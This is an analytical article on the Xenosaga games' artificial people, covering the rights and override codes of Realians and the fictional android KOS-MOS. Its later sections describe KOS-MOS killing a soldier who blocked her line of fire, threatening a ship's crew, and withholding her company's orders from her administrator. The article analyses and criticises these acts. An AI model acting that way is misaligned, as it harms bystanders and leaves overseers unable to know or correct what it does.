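# KOS-MOS and the Realians: artificial people in the Xenosaga games

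## What is Xenosaga, and what kinds of artificial people does it contain?

Xenosaga is a trilogy of science-fiction role-playing games for the PlayStation 2, which the Japanese studio Monolith Soft developed and Namco published between 2002 and 2006. The games take place more than five thousand years in the future, when humans share the galaxy with artificial people they have made. KOS-MOS, one of the two central characters, is a battle android made entirely of machinery. The Realians are synthetic humans with intelligence and emotions, and companies mass-produce them for work and war. Much of the plot concerns what makers have the right to do with the artificial people they create, and whether those people's minds are their own.

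### The games and their makers

*Episode I: Der Wille zur Macht* came out in Japan in February 2002 and in North America a year later. *Episode II: Jenseits von Gut und Böse* followed in June 2004 and *Episode III: Also sprach Zarathustra* in July 2006. The German subtitles are titles of books by Friedrich Nietzsche. The series' creator, Tetsuya Takahashi, made the game *Xenogears* at the publisher Square before leaving to found Monolith Soft in 1999. He wrote the scenario of Episode I with his wife, Soraya Saga.

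Saga wrote about half of that story and script, according to Xenogears Xenosaga Study Guide's *The History of Xenogears and Xenosaga*, a fan-written history that draws heavily on Japanese interviews. It credits Saga with the Realians, the scientist's family at the centre of their story, and the laws on altering human bodies that form their background, and Takahashi with KOS-MOS and the engineers who build her. The two main kinds of artificial person in the series therefore came from different writers, which may partly explain why the games never quite settle how the two are related.

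Takahashi told the website GameSpot in June 2001 that he planned six episodes in three major parts, and that he had already plotted the story to the middle of the fifth. Only three episodes were released, and Xenogears Xenosaga Study Guide argues that they cover only what was meant for the first two, a third of the plan. That is a reconstruction from scattered remarks, such as Takahashi's comment in 2003 that Episode I had shown about 20 percent of "the complete scene", and it could easily be wrong.

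The change of staff is better documented. After Episode I, Takahashi stepped back to a supervising role and gave the series to a younger team. Norihiko Yonesaka, who had been one of the scenario writers for Episode I's quests, turned Takahashi and Saga's draft into the script of Episode II, condensing it and cutting several events to fit it into one game. He also wrote the script of Episode III. Saga left the series after Episode II and later commented that the cuts had changed the plan for Episode III too. When something about KOS-MOS or the Realians in Episode III differs from Episode I, the change may be a revelation that Takahashi had in mind from the start or a later repair, and a player usually cannot tell which.

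GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo awakens JRPG hopes after 20 years* reported in July 2026 that fans were hoping for a re-release of the trilogy after the Realian girl MOMO made a cameo in a new edition of Nintendo's *Xenoblade Chronicles 2*. No company had announced a re-release by late 2026.

### The world of T.C. 4767

The story begins in the year T.C. 4767 of a new calendar. Humanity has lost Earth and lives under the Galaxy Federation, a republic of about half a million self-governing planetary states. Most of what follows comes from Episode I's in-game encyclopedia. Xeno Series Wiki's *Database (XS1)* reproduces all 245 of its entries.

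The Federation's enemy is the Gnosis, hostile beings that exist in a dimension apart from physical space. Weapons normally cannot make contact with them, yet anyone a Gnosis touches turns white and shatters into dust. A technology called the Hilbert Effect makes the Gnosis vulnerable. According to the database, certain wave energies exist both in the physical realm and in the "imaginary" realm of the Gnosis. The Hilbert Effect translates these energies into a common language within a bounded region, so that the two realms intersect there and ordinary guns work on the Gnosis. The physics is fictional and only borrows the term "imaginary" from mathematics, but the effect drives much of the plot because a fleet's survival depends on whoever can produce it.

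The military's equipment for producing it weighs over ten tons. It consists of a block about fifteen metres on a side, which looks like a supercomputer, and a mass-produced Realian called a 100-Series Observational Unit, who serves as its terminal. Warships carry amplifiers for it, but an amplifier is useless without its Realian, as the crew of the cruiser *Woglinde* find out when the Gnosis attack early in Episode I. KOS-MOS carries the same technology in a body the size of a woman's, and her field ordinarily reaches about 300,000 kilometres.

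KOS-MOS's manufacturer is Vector Industries, the largest conglomerate in the Federation, which makes almost everything from food to battleships. Vector supplies 98 percent of the facilities and resources of the agency that runs the galaxy's communication and travel network, and its founder, Wilhelm, used to head the Federation's highest governing committee. Vector's Third Research and Development Division handles only Realians, while its First Division, a software department, is responsible for KOS-MOS.

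Shion Uzuki, the trilogy's 22-year-old heroine, is the First Division's chief engineer on the KOS-MOS project. The database entry on KOS-MOS calls Shion "her creator", but other entries credit the original software and hardware to Kevin Winnicot, Shion's predecessor and boyfriend, and the present body to Vector's Second Division. Kevin died two years before the story opens, when the prototype went out of control.

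Shion was born on the planet Miltia, which saw the worst fighting of the Miltian Conflict fourteen years earlier. The war eventually drew in the whole Federation. During it, combat Realians lost the ability to tell friend from foe, and Xeno Series Wiki recounts that they killed Shion's parents. The Federation's response to the war included laws recognising Realians' basic rights. Shion also lost her lover to the other kind of artificial person, yet she has spent her adult life building and defending both kinds.

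### Androids, Realians, cyborgs and altered humans

The database defines an android as an artificial humanoid life form, which includes Realians. One character remarks, "It's hard to believe they're making an android in this day and age," but according to the entry, Realians could also count as androids because they are artificial and have a biological structure nearly identical to that of humans. The character clearly means a humanoid machine, and the word applies to KOS-MOS here in that narrower sense.

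Realians are made by molecular bioengineering, and manufacturers choose the material to suit the job. Some Realians are carbon-based duplicates of humans, others are silicon or liquid metal, and many aboard the *Woglinde* are carbon-silicon hybrids. Realians eat but cannot have children, and specialised doctors called counselors look after their physical and mental health. Makers sharpen the senses of weapons-grade Realians and modify their emotions so that fear does not surface in battle. MOMO, the prototype of the 100-Series, looks like a twelve-year-old girl because the scientist Joachim Mizrahi made her in the likeness of his dead daughter.

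Realians have grown bodies, but like androids they also depend on software. According to the database, several companies build Realians, and all of them rely on Vector for the basic program, "in other words the central nervous system". A Realian's nerves are in some sense software under Vector's control, though the games never explain how. Xenosaga Wiki, another fan encyclopedia, adds that the emotions of both humanoid Realians and androids come from an "artificial personality layer", which is separate from their intelligence and which designers match to the owner's appearance and function. KOS-MOS has a component of this sort, a simulated personality that helps her communicate. Realians and androids differ much more in their bodies than in how engineers give them a character.

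Cyborgs, by contrast, begin as human beings. The database defines a cyborg as a living organism with artificial organs and describes the technology as obsolete. The one important example is Ziggurat 8, or Ziggy, formerly a police officer named Jan Sauer, who died in T.C. 4667 at the age of thirty. Federation law makes dead bodies public property, and two years later Sauer was revived as a combat cyborg. A century later, he regards himself as government equipment and keeps having his remaining human parts replaced, while MOMO, whom he guards, longs to be human. Xenogears Xenosaga Study Guide quotes, in translation, Takahashi's explanation that the designers left Ziggy's mechanical parts visible to make him look like a relic.

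Genetically modified humans exist in Xenosaga because of the Life Recycling Act, a law of T.C. 4591. Its drafters intended it to make use of scarce human resources at the height of the cyborg age, but over time officials extended it to permit cloning and the re-engineering of genes and nerves. The Federation did not repeal it until T.C. 4754, just after the Miltian Conflict began. Some people bought stronger bodies or larger mental capacity under the Act, while others had no choice about being modified. Andrew Cherenkov, an officer on the *Woglinde*, began life in a military programme for super soldiers. The most extreme case is the U.R.T.V.s, 669 numbered children whom the geneticist Dmitri Yuriev bred from a single embryonic culture as a weapon against a cosmic entity called U-DO. One of them, known as Jr., is a playable character.

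The U.R.T.V.s make it hard to believe that manufacture separates Realians from humans in this world. Yuriev produced them in a batch, for a purpose, with serial numbers, but the database still describes Jr. as a human, with "created" in quotation marks. Ziggy was born human and has a human past, but the state owns him. Neither what a body is made of nor how it was made determines how the Federation treats the person.

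### Why build a machine?

Against this background, KOS-MOS looks like a step backwards, because mechanical bodies belong to the age of cyborgs. The industry stopped developing new cyborgs when Realians arrived, and a later law against altering the human body ended upgrades to existing ones. A company that wants a tireless soldier can order a Realian with the right senses and no fear, so it should have little use for a mechanical one.

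One practical reason for building KOS-MOS is the Hilbert Effect, since Vector has fitted into her a system that otherwise fills a room. There is also a commercial reason. An operator in Episode I says that commercial models do much better when the military version has seen action, and the database's writers take this to mean that Vector intends to sell KOS-MOS to consumers once she has a war record.

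The answer in the entry on androids concerns her mind. In T.C. 4767, the normal kind of artificial intelligence is "simulated" AI, which relies on the spontaneous growth of networks. Vector is still trying to create a completely man-made AI, which no one has achieved. The entry doesn't elaborate, but the contrast is clear enough in outline. Engineers of a simulated AI provide a network and let a mind develop from it, without specifying the result. A man-made AI would be one that its engineers had designed throughout. "Simulated" is an odd label, because in everyday English it would fit the designed mind better than the one that grew by itself. The word also appears in KOS-MOS's "simulated personality", where it seems to mean only that the personality is an interface.

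It is unclear where Realians fall in this scheme. The entry mentions simulated AI directly after discussing Realians, which seems to imply that Realian minds are the spontaneous kind. But Vector writes their basic program and gives each one a slight bias of character before it leaves the factory. The network also contains many AIs without bodies, such as the Porters that keep its records, and the database does not classify these either.

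Shion's team does not fully understand KOS-MOS, although one would expect a completely man-made mind to be intelligible to its makers. Another entry describes her central components and their software as a "black box". Kevin, who designed them, is dead, and the team maintains a machine whose core it cannot read. Episode III eventually connects that core with Mary Magdalene, which makes it doubtful that Vector's AI was ever man-made.

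### Borrowed androids

According to the database, the word "android" comes from *Tomorrow's Eve*, a novel by the French writer Villiers de l'Isle-Adam in which an inventor builds an artificial woman named Hadaly. The word is older, but the 1886 novel made it popular. Hadaly is a better parallel for KOS-MOS than the short entry shows. The inventor, a fictional Thomas Edison, gives her the looks of a living woman and plans to supply her conversation from recordings. Then the spirit of a different woman begins to speak through her, which Edison did not design and cannot explain.

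A second borrowing is a joke in the serial number of an artificial dog. Ziggy, when he was still Jan Sauer, gave the dog to his stepson because he could not afford a real one on a policeman's pay. Its serial number is Nexus 6, the model name of the manufactured people in Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and in *Blade Runner*, the film based on it. Dick's characters also buy artificial animals when real ones cost too much. The database mentions neither work, but it notes that the dog's lifespan runs well beyond four years, which is the most that a Nexus-6 gets in the film. Xenogears Xenosaga Study Guide names *Blade Runner* as an influence on the Realian storyline, a claim the dog makes easy to accept, although the guide doesn't quote either creator saying so.

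Two sisters, Mary and Shelley, took the surname Godwin after their rescue from a company that had used them as test subjects. Their names allude to Mary Shelley, who wrote *Frankenstein* and was born Mary Godwin, but the database doesn't comment on this. Its entry headed "creator and creation" briefly states the theme that all these allusions share: "God and man. Man and Realian."

### What the evidence is

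Information about these characters comes from the games' scenes, their in-game databases, and official guidebooks and interviews. Most of the guidebooks never appeared in English, so English-speaking readers depend on fan translators, and on fan sites for transcripts.

The scenes matter most, though even they differ between releases. For North America, the publisher softened several scenes in which the villain Albedo torments MOMO, including one in which he throws away the corpse of another Realian. English-speaking players therefore saw a milder picture of how people treat Realians than Japanese players did.

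The database is official, but its writers joked and, knowing that sequels were coming, often pretended to know less than they did. Their whole entry on a safeguard in the Realian nervous system amounts to saying that the details are unknown. The text also changed between games. Xeno Series Wiki's *Realian* prints the entries from Episode I and Episode III together, and they differ in emphasis even on basic matters such as the Realians' former legal status. Fan sites reproduce the games' wording well but are less reliable in interpreting it. The same page opens with a fan's summary that describes Realians as "inorganic", which the entries below it contradict, since some Realians are carbon-based copies of human beings.

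## What rights do Realians have, and how are they still used?

Before the Miltian Conflict, Federation law classed Realians as equipment, and manufacturers suppressed their emotions to make them better servants. After the war, the Federation recognised their basic human rights. But manufacturers can still dull the fear of Realian soldiers. They also give all Realians much the same personality and build in secret commands that override their own wishes.

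### Equipment with rights

According to the Episode I database's entry on Realians, reprinted on Xeno Series Wiki, their basic rights "equal those of humans and are recognized by law". Nothing in the entry suggests that they were ever equipment. The Episode III entry begins with their former status as equipment. Right after the sentence on their rights, it describes the "emergency control codes" that manufacturers install for "merchandise control and crisis management purposes". Episode I also describes these codes, but in a separate entry that a player could easily miss.

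The Japanese texts are vaguer about Realians' status. Two spin-offs, the minigame collection *Xenosaga Freaks* and the Nintendo DS remake *Xenosaga I & II*, state in the present tense that the law treats Realians as equipment, although they have intelligence and emotions. Both entries then date the recognition of Realians' rights to after the war, so the present tense may just be loose writing. It could also be accurate, if the Federation gave Realians rights but still classified them as equipment.

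According to the Xeno Series Wiki, Realians gained their new rights through the Miltian Charter, which the Episode I database describes in one line as a body of Federation laws enacted after the war. Federation law takes precedence over the laws of member states, so the charter should apply in all of them. But none of the entries lists the rights, so a player can't learn from them whether a Realian can refuse an order, leave an employer or vote. Companies still design Realians for whatever job a customer wants done.

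### What manufacturers may still do

Since the war it has been illegal to alter a Realian's emotions, except in the military and in dangerous occupations such as terraforming. Soldiers are exempt because fear and similar feelings would interfere with fighting. These exceptions cover much of what people want Realians for. According to the database entry on combat models, also reproduced on Xeno Series Wiki, Realians in general are designed not to feel fear, with "occasional anomalies". Apparently the law allows manufacturers to leave out an emotion that an owner would not be allowed to remove.

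Every Realian's mind also starts with a slight bias, so Realians tend to have similar personalities. The database says this is done to keep Realians from committing crimes, and out of consideration for humans who might feel threatened by Realians' "superiority" (in certain specialised skills). The second reason is much stranger. Most societies try to raise law-abiding children, but here companies shape the character of one group to make another comfortable, even though the law counts them as equals.

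Only Vector may modify a Realian's central nervous system beyond routine maintenance, and according to the Episode III entry the work must take place at its Third Division. Realians also leave the factory with security measures that restrict maintenance to qualified people and properly equipped facilities, which keeps criminals from using them. These precautions are sensible, but they leave every Realian dependent on one company for any major work on her mind. Most counselors also work for the manufacturers, so a Realian who suspects that something is wrong with her mind will usually have to raise it with the people who made it.

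The most extreme controls on Realians are the emergency override codes, which govern their emotions or the actions that result from them. Anyone who knows a code can easily run it from a Connection Gear, the handheld computer that Shion carries. Because Realians have legal rights, the codes are for emergencies only. Vector tells only the Third Division and a limited number of other employees that the codes exist. This secrecy makes the restriction hard to enforce, because a court can't punish the misuse of codes it doesn't know about.

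There is a real case for such codes. Xeno Series Wiki's *Febronia* recounts that combat Realians went berserk during the Miltian Conflict when the Song of Nephilim was switched on. MOMO's maker, Joachim Mizrahi, built this giant machine, which emits a song only certain individuals can hear. A reliable way of stopping the Realians might have saved Shion's parents. But the Realians went berserk because an outside signal took control of them, and an override code gives outsiders another way to take control.

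### The quarrel aboard the *Woglinde*

Shion has a side job counselling Realians. Early in Episode I, she is looking after combat models in the *Woglinde*'s maintenance lab when a pilot, Lieutenant Luis Virgil, comes in and complains about the smell. According to Van Hecke's *Xenosaga*, a fan guide to the Japanese version, the two quarrel, with Shion referring to the Realians as people and Virgil insisting on calling them "products". Xeno Series Wiki's *Luis Virgil* adds his best argument, that Shion's own employer classifies Realians as merchandise and has installed an override code in them. The Episode III database confirms both points.

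When the Gnosis attack, one of the combat Realians directs Shion to an escape pod. She wants everyone to leave together, but the Realian insists on staying behind to fight. Virgil has lost two of his men and realised that his weapons can't harm the Gnosis. He takes Shion's Connection Gear and uses it to make the nearby combat Realians seize the Gnosis and blow themselves up. Shion objects that this violates the Realians' rights, but Virgil does it anyway, and the blast doesn't damage the Gnosis.

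According to Xeno Series Wiki's *Plot summary of Xenosaga Episode I*, Virgil invokes the Miltian Charter to establish his jurisdiction over the situation. If the law that grants Realians rights also lets an officer set those rights aside in an emergency, he doesn't need to show that Realians have none. The summary doesn't specify a provision, but the emergency exception for override codes is the most likely basis.

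Judged by the database, Virgil's claim looks weak. There was an emergency, but the codes are a Vector secret, and he is a marine with a stolen terminal who shouldn't know they exist. He also doesn't respect the law he is citing. According to Xeno Series Wiki, he considers the charter a "load of crap".

His point about Shion is harder to dismiss. He says she could have removed the self-destruct function but left it in place because of protocol. Shion clearly cares about Realians. She once asked Vector for a transfer to the division that makes them, for reasons she kept to herself. Yet she counsels soldiers in the lab knowing there is a bomb inside them, and there is no sign that she tells them.

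### Realian tissue, and what happened to Virgil

After the quarrel in the lab, Shion wonders about the hardened skin on Virgil's face, a symptom of DME addiction. People become addicted by eating Realian tissue, mainly from the central nervous system. The blood carries the tissue to the brain, where it changes the structure of the nerves and the user's physical and mental state. Sometimes an allergic reaction kills the user. Survivors have to keep eating fresh tissue to avoid withdrawal, and doctors have no complete cure because the Realian tissue grows and mutates along with the addict's own nerves. An active black market sells the tissue as a recreational drug in parts of the galaxy beyond the Federation's control. The charter has little force there, but Virgil is a serving Federation officer, and the military still lets him fly despite his visible symptoms.

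Manufacturers have also made Realians for sex, according to Xeno Series Wiki, although the database entries it reprints don't mention Realians made for this purpose. Nothing in the wiki's account suggests that this is illegal. If it is legal, a company can decide to make someone for sex before she exists and can have a say, even though she will have full basic rights.

According to the Episode III database entry on Virgil, the exact cause of his hatred of Realians is unknown but relates to something that happened while he was a soldier on Miltia. The entry on Febronia largely explains it. Febronia was a Realian who found him wounded and transplanted some of her own tissue into him to save his life. They met often afterward and fell in love. When the combat Realians went out of control, they killed her in front of Virgil and the young Shion as she shielded them. According to Xeno Series Wiki,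 the Realians also ate her, and Virgil coped by convincing himself that he had never loved her.

Shion had at least as much reason as Virgil to hate Realians. In Episode I she relives combat Realians murdering her sick mother, according to *What the hell happened?*, GamesRadar's summary of the first two games. But Febronia had looked after her as a child. Shion suppressed her memories of the war and grew up to defend Realians, while Virgil remembered it and turned against them.

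It is less clear how Virgil became an addict. According to the official guidebook to Episode I, in Van Hecke's translation, he dismantled Realians during the war and took them into his own body, apparently to understand them more deeply. The entry on him in *Xenosaga Freaks* also describes him consuming tissue from dismantled Realians. The fan-written site TV Tropes connects his condition with Febronia's donation, which would make it a side effect of the transplant. However, DME addiction comes from eating tissue, and neither of the Episode III entries links it to the transplant. Perhaps he began consuming Realian tissue because of Febronia, but that is a guess.

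### MOMO and the Kirschwassers

MOMO seems better protected than most Realians because she has a legal guardian, Joachim's widow Juli Mizrahi, but this makes little difference to how people use her. Joachim hid his research data in her unconscious, and both the Federation and its enemies want it. When MOMO first appears, she is a prisoner of the U-TIC Organization, a private military power that grew out of Joachim's research institute. The Federation's committee on the Gnosis, of which Juli is a leading member, sends Ziggy to rescue her. His briefing is largely about the data and the danger of letting U-TIC have it. In Episode II, Albedo forces her to undo the seal in her mind, which, as GamesRadar explains, reveals the way to the closed-off planet of Old Miltia.

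Joachim seems to have wanted MOMO to be a daughter as well as a secure place to keep his data. According to the Episode III database, he meant to move her one day into an adult body that might be able to bear a child, which no other known Realian can do. MOMO thinks of him as her father. According to her profile on Monolith Soft's website, translated in Van Hecke's guide, she does good deeds in the hope of meeting him in heaven. She would like to meet Juli too, but her hosts tell her that Juli is very busy.

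Joachim also built the Kirschwassers, observational Realians meant to collect data for MOMO. Their name is German for cherry brandy, presumably a play on the name of his dead daughter, Sakura, which is Japanese for cherry blossom. Albedo travels with a Kirschwasser. In the Japanese version of Episode I, MOMO has to watch as he twists the arm of a Kirschwasser's corpse and then throws the body away. Joachim loved MOMO as his child and made the Kirschwassers as research material for her, but they would all have had the same legal status at the time.

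### Febronia's sisters

Febronia raised Shion, but Joachim designed her for U-TIC's experiments in connecting a mind to the Zohar, the golden monolith that most factions in the story are trying to control. According to Xenosaga Wiki, she had both human and synthetic organs because the link required someone as close to human as possible. This was before the charter, and Shion's family owned her.

U-TIC went further with Febronia's two younger sisters, Cecily and Cathe. Sergius XVII, the head of a religious order, had Joachim make them from her data. They lived with Febronia on Miltia and made friends with Shion. According to Xeno Series Wiki, U-TIC built them into a machine for controlling the Zohar shortly before the last battle there. Xenosaga Wiki says their amputated bodies floated in transparent pods on life support, while their minds lived in a simulation where they always played near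 a tree with their older sister. They stayed there for fourteen years. The Federation recognised the rights of Realians during that time, but nobody came for the sisters because Miltia was closed off.

Shion's party finds the sisters in Episode II. Sergius explains that they were difficult to use in their natural state, so their minds had to be isolated from the outside world. He calls them "tools created specifically for that purpose". This is the old legal view of Realians, and Shion furiously rejects it. But KOS-MOS has already told the party that separating the sisters from the machine would kill them, and she now prepares to shoot them to cut the connection to the Zohar. Shion stands in front of the gun until a vision of Febronia asks her to set the sisters free, then steps aside and tells KOS-MOS to fire.

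The scene resembles Virgil's detonation of the combat Realians. In both cases a human gives the order, the Realians have no say, and the killing fails to achieve its purpose, here because the weapon that Sergius is activating starts up anyway. Shion has far better reasons than Virgil did, and she is acting on a plea from the sisters' closest relative. How much better her reasons are depends on what was left of the sisters. KOS-MOS says that they had lost their individuality and consciousness, in which case there was nobody left to wrong. If they were still playing by the tree, Shion ended the only life they knew, one that seemed happy to them.

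### Two humans in the same position

Ziggy's case is in some ways worse than MOMO's. After he leaves to rescue her, Juli tells the committee that he died by shooting himself when he was Jan Sauer, and the other members wonder whether they can trust him to finish the job. The state therefore revived a man who had chosen to die. The repeal of the Life Recycling Act did not release him, because the bodies of the dead remain public property. He has a reputation for picking difficult missions. Realians gained rights when the Federation stopped seeing them only as equipment, but Ziggy wants to become more like a machine by replacing his last human parts. This wish fits his history, since a machine could not grieve.

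Cherenkov, the super soldier aboard the *Woglinde* and secretly a U-TIC agent, could not stop killing in peacetime. After a string of murders, the state sentenced him to what the database calls a Type 7 personality corrective procedure, which every violent criminal with a brain abnormality receives. Doctors put a nanomachine in his brain to suppress emotional impulses and marked his forehead at the molecular level so that a sign would appear whenever his feelings passed a threshold. He then had to take medication. His wife, who had been his lawyer, supervised this and reminded him that she would be held responsible. He killed her and her clone. Facing the most extreme version of the procedure, he killed the facility's staff and joined U-TIC.

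The treatment is close to what manufacturers do to combat Realians, except that the state altered Cherenkov's emotions after he had committed murder, while manufacturers alter a combat Realian's before she has done anything. The aims are also opposed, since Cherenkov's doctors wanted to make a soldier safe for civilian life and the designers of combat Realians remove the feelings that might make a soldier hesitate or run. His story casts doubt on the whole technique, because the correction suppressed his anger for a while without dealing with the loneliness behind it.

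### Who speaks for the Realians?

Humans do most of the arguing about Realians' rights, as when Shion and Virgil quarrel over Realians in the maintenance lab. The Episode I database describes a Federation assembly with representatives from the member states, but it mentions none for Realians, nor any Realian party, union or movement. Realians can nonetheless be given responsibility. The Federation sent one named Canaan, who was legally equipment at the time, into the Miltian Conflict to recover the U.R.T.V.s with chaos, one of the trilogy's playable characters, as GamesRadar notes.

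The lack of a movement may be an oversight by the writers, who had a lot of other plot to cover, but it also fits the way Realians are made. A population whose minds all start with the same bias, partly so that humans won't feel threatened, is unlikely to produce many agitators. The combat Realian who sends Shion to safety seems to choose freely and bravely, and perhaps he does, but he was made not to feel fear, and Virgil could have overruled him from a handheld computer if he had wanted to leave with her.

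MOMO often speaks up for herself, but she wants to be human, which wouldn't help other Realians. Febronia comes closest to making a political demand. In Episode I, fourteen years after her death, she appears to Shion, whose family owned her. She says she longed for a place where Realians could find peace, and asks Shion for her sisters' release from the "binding spell" that humans put on them to control the Zohar.

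## Whose orders does KOS-MOS follow, and when does she depart from them?

KOS-MOS's own engineers struggle to control her, whereas anyone who knows the right code can override a Realian. She follows instructions from Vector's leadership that Shion, the engineer in charge of her, knows nothing about. She protects Shion but doesn't always obey her. A fixed set of priorities explains most of what KOS-MOS does in Episode I, including a killing and a rescue, but not how she can switch herself on or what happens when her eyes turn from red to blue.

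### Her priorities and her emotion program

According to the Episode I database on Xeno Series Wiki, KOS-MOS acts on "logic, probability, and completion of her mission above all else". She also protects Shion unconditionally. These rules would conflict if she could save Shion's life only by giving up the mission, and it is unclear from the entry which she would follow.

KOS-MOS's priorities appear to be logic, probability and duty. Van Hecke's translation of a profile from Monolith Soft's website has "the establishment" instead of "probability", which would make her loyal to whoever is in power. That wording is probably a mistake, because the Japanese words for "probability" and "establishment" are both pronounced *kakuritsu*, and the database has "probability" in the same place.

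Early in Episode I, Shion joins KOS-MOS in a simulation for a combat test. She tells KOS-MOS that she will have to go back to sleep afterwards and asks whether this makes her sad. In Van Hecke's translation of the Japanese script, KOS-MOS replies that her emotion program exists to make her easier for humans to use, and in particular to preserve her relations with Shion. She will imitate sadness if the program determines that it is necessary, but it is not necessary now. Shion admits that she is the one who feels lonely, and KOS-MOS says that illogical human emotions are incomprehensible to her.

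Any sadness she shows would therefore be the result of a calculation. The program assesses the situation and displays emotion if it determines that doing so would be useful. The emotion never changes what she wants, whereas a person who was sad about being switched off might try to prevent it. The database, however, describes the aim of the KOS-MOS project as an "emotively controlled OS", which sounds like a machine steered by its emotions. Either Shion's team is still far from its goal or the phrase is imprecise.

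A later scene shows how hard it is to tell what the program is doing. MOMO has just heard people call her father, Joachim, a maniac, and Shion is comforting her. KOS-MOS remarks that Joachim's basic research on the Gnosis is useful for current weapons. Shion praises her for a well-timed emotional response. KOS-MOS answers that she didn't think the situation called for attention to human relations, but is happy if the remark served that purpose. Shion later checks her data from that moment and finds that the deepest level of activity was flat, so as far as the instruments could show, KOS-MOS had not meant to be kind.

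### The Archetype and Kevin's black boxes

Shion was looking for that activity because Kevin had once told her he thought KOS-MOS had a heart. He had noticed something like a very weak pulse in KOS-MOS. Shion took the idea seriously because engineers had designed KOS-MOS's neural framework to reproduce the human brain.

The Archetype, the KOS-MOS prototype, killed Kevin. According to Xeno Series Wiki's plot summary, this happened at a Vector laboratory on Carioca, which Cherenkov and other U-TIC soldiers had broken into with the help of a cloaked man. The Archetype malfunctioned and began killing U-TIC soldiers and Vector employees indiscriminately. In the flashback Van Hecke describes, Kevin dies trying to protect Shion from the Archetype, and Shion destroys it.

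Episode III reveals that Kevin arranged the incident. He is the man in the scarlet cloak who stands beside Wilhelm, Vector's founder, throughout Episode I. His death allowed him to leave Vector and serve Wilhelm privately, and it put Shion in charge of KOS-MOS. Shion's new role may have mattered as much as his departure, because Wilhelm takes a close interest in keeping her and KOS-MOS together. But if Kevin wanted Shion to survive, he took an enormous risk. The machine he let loose attacked everyone in the building, and she lived only because he got in its way.

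Kevin was also the only person on the team who knew KOS-MOS thoroughly. Allen Ridgeley, Shion's assistant, tells MOMO that the engineers are working through Kevin's black boxes a little at a time to get closer to KOS-MOS's original form. Kevin even designed NATARAJA, the system that lets Shion enter KOS-MOS's mind.

Although Shion is KOS-MOS's administrator, she doesn't know everything KOS-MOS knows. When they find the golden object that the Gnosis took from the *Woglinde*, KOS-MOS identifies it as an emulator, a copy of the Zohar. Shion asks how KOS-MOS can know this, since nobody on the team put it in her memory. Cherenkov, who is dying nearby, is surprised that KOS-MOS's own developer didn't know.

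### She wakes up and shoots Virgil

KOS-MOS's ability to start herself was disabled after the Archetype's rampage. According to Xeno Series Wiki, it has been disabled for two years when she begins to activate aboard the *Woglinde*. Only Shion has the access codes, and she is asleep. The Vector staff are terrified because they remember the rampage. KOS-MOS then breaks through a wall and frees Shion from a Gnosis that has begun to turn her white.

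The rescue fits her priorities, but they can't explain how she woke up, because a machine that is switched off can't act on a rule about protecting someone. Part of KOS-MOS must have been running already, or someone must have started her from outside. The alarm from the laboratory goes off before the Gnosis reach the ship, so she wasn't simply reacting to the attack. Kevin may have hidden in the black boxes a second way to start her, or Vector may have sent a signal. Either would explain the event without assuming she has a will of her own, though the scene confirms neither.

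Shortly afterwards, Shion, Allen, Virgil and KOS-MOS are fighting the Gnosis in the hangar. Two of the creatures land behind Shion, and Virgil runs to help her. He keeps getting between KOS-MOS and her targets, so she fires through him, killing him, and then destroys them. Shion drops her rifle and nearly vomits.

KOS-MOS defends shooting Virgil by saying that moving around him would have reduced her attack power by less than 30 percent, while killing him first reduced it by no more than 0.2 percent. Her assigned duty was to protect Vector's personnel, meaning Shion and Allen, and she had no instructions to protect soldiers. She adds that the last escape pod has only two seats.

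Her priorities fully explain this. She gives Virgil's life no weight and treats him only as an obstacle. When Shion objects that KOS-MOS was powerful enough to save her without sacrificing him, KOS-MOS says that she chose the more reliable option, and never claims it was the only one. Under these instructions, any improvement in Shion's chances would justify killing any number of strangers.

The calculation is also less rigorous than it sounds, because it counts only KOS-MOS's firepower, although Virgil was armed and on his way to defend Shion. The point about the seats is even weaker. Cherenkov was in the hangar too, and KOS-MOS didn't shoot him. He escaped the ship in a spacesuit on the outside of the pod, and Virgil might have done the same.

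When Shion asks KOS-MOS whether she has a conscience, KOS-MOS answers that she is a weapon, as Shion should know better than anyone. KOS-MOS has just killed Virgil, but she uses his death to persuade Shion to get into the pod. She says that if Shion wants to grieve for him she should stay alive, because otherwise he will have died for nothing. The argument is strange coming from her, and it shows that she is good at using human emotions even though she finds them incomprehensible.

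### The escape pod

After the *Woglinde* breaks up, KOS-MOS drifts through the wreckage to the *Elsa*, a cargo ship whose crew have come to salvage it. She orders the captain, Matthews, to take her to Second Miltia. He refuses, so she cracks the bridge window with one punch and points out that nobody inside is wearing a spacesuit. She calls her offer to let them live one of "good faith".

Shion, Allen and Cherenkov are still adrift in the pod. KOS-MOS tells Shion over the radio that the company has instructed her to go to Second Miltia and has given her no instructions about the pod. Its oxygen will run out in about 46 hours. She puts the chance of a rescue ship arriving within 15 hours at 96 percent, so Shion and Allen will probably be fine. The risk of suffocation is below 4 percent, since a ship could still come in the following 31 hours.

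This is harder to reconcile with unconditional protection. If Shion's safety always came first, KOS-MOS would accept almost any delay to remove even a small risk to her. Instead, KOS-MOS acts as though the mission comes first once Shion is safe enough. She might have judged that a military rescue ship was safer for Shion than a smuggler's freighter, but she doesn't give this as a reason.

Shion threatens to open the pod's hatch, which would kill both her and Allen. In Van Hecke's translation, KOS-MOS pauses as if processing this, tells her to go ahead, and walks away. Shion turns the lever and an alarm sounds. Then chaos, a member of the *Elsa*'s crew, wakes up and suggests helping Shion. He puts a hand on KOS-MOS's shoulder, says she doesn't seem to object, and asks Matthews for permission. In Xeno Series Wiki's summary, KOS-MOS relents at chaos's urging, but in the translated script she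 never says yes.

So the threat alone didn't change KOS-MOS's mind. She presumably thought Shion was bluffing, which would be consistent with her priorities but a serious mistake, since Shion was angry enough about Virgil to do something reckless. KOS-MOS's calculations about rescue ships and firing angles may be excellent, but they also depend on predicting what people will do, and her ranking of goals can't protect anyone if those predictions are wrong.

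Putting herself in danger is still one of the few ways Shion can influence KOS-MOS. It works better in Episode II, when Shion stands between KOS-MOS's gun and Febronia's sisters.

### Orders from above

KOS-MOS's instructions about Second Miltia come from someone other than Shion. Before she finds the *Elsa*, she talks with someone while in open space, though the script gives only her side. She reports that the object the Gnosis took was an emulator and acknowledges an order to continue with "the original plan". She has also fired a transmitter after the Gnosis so that Vector's headquarters can follow them. Aboard the *Elsa*, Shion asks her twice what the company's instructions are. KOS-MOS ignores the question, reports a fault in one of her sensors and tells Shion to fix it, since that is her job.

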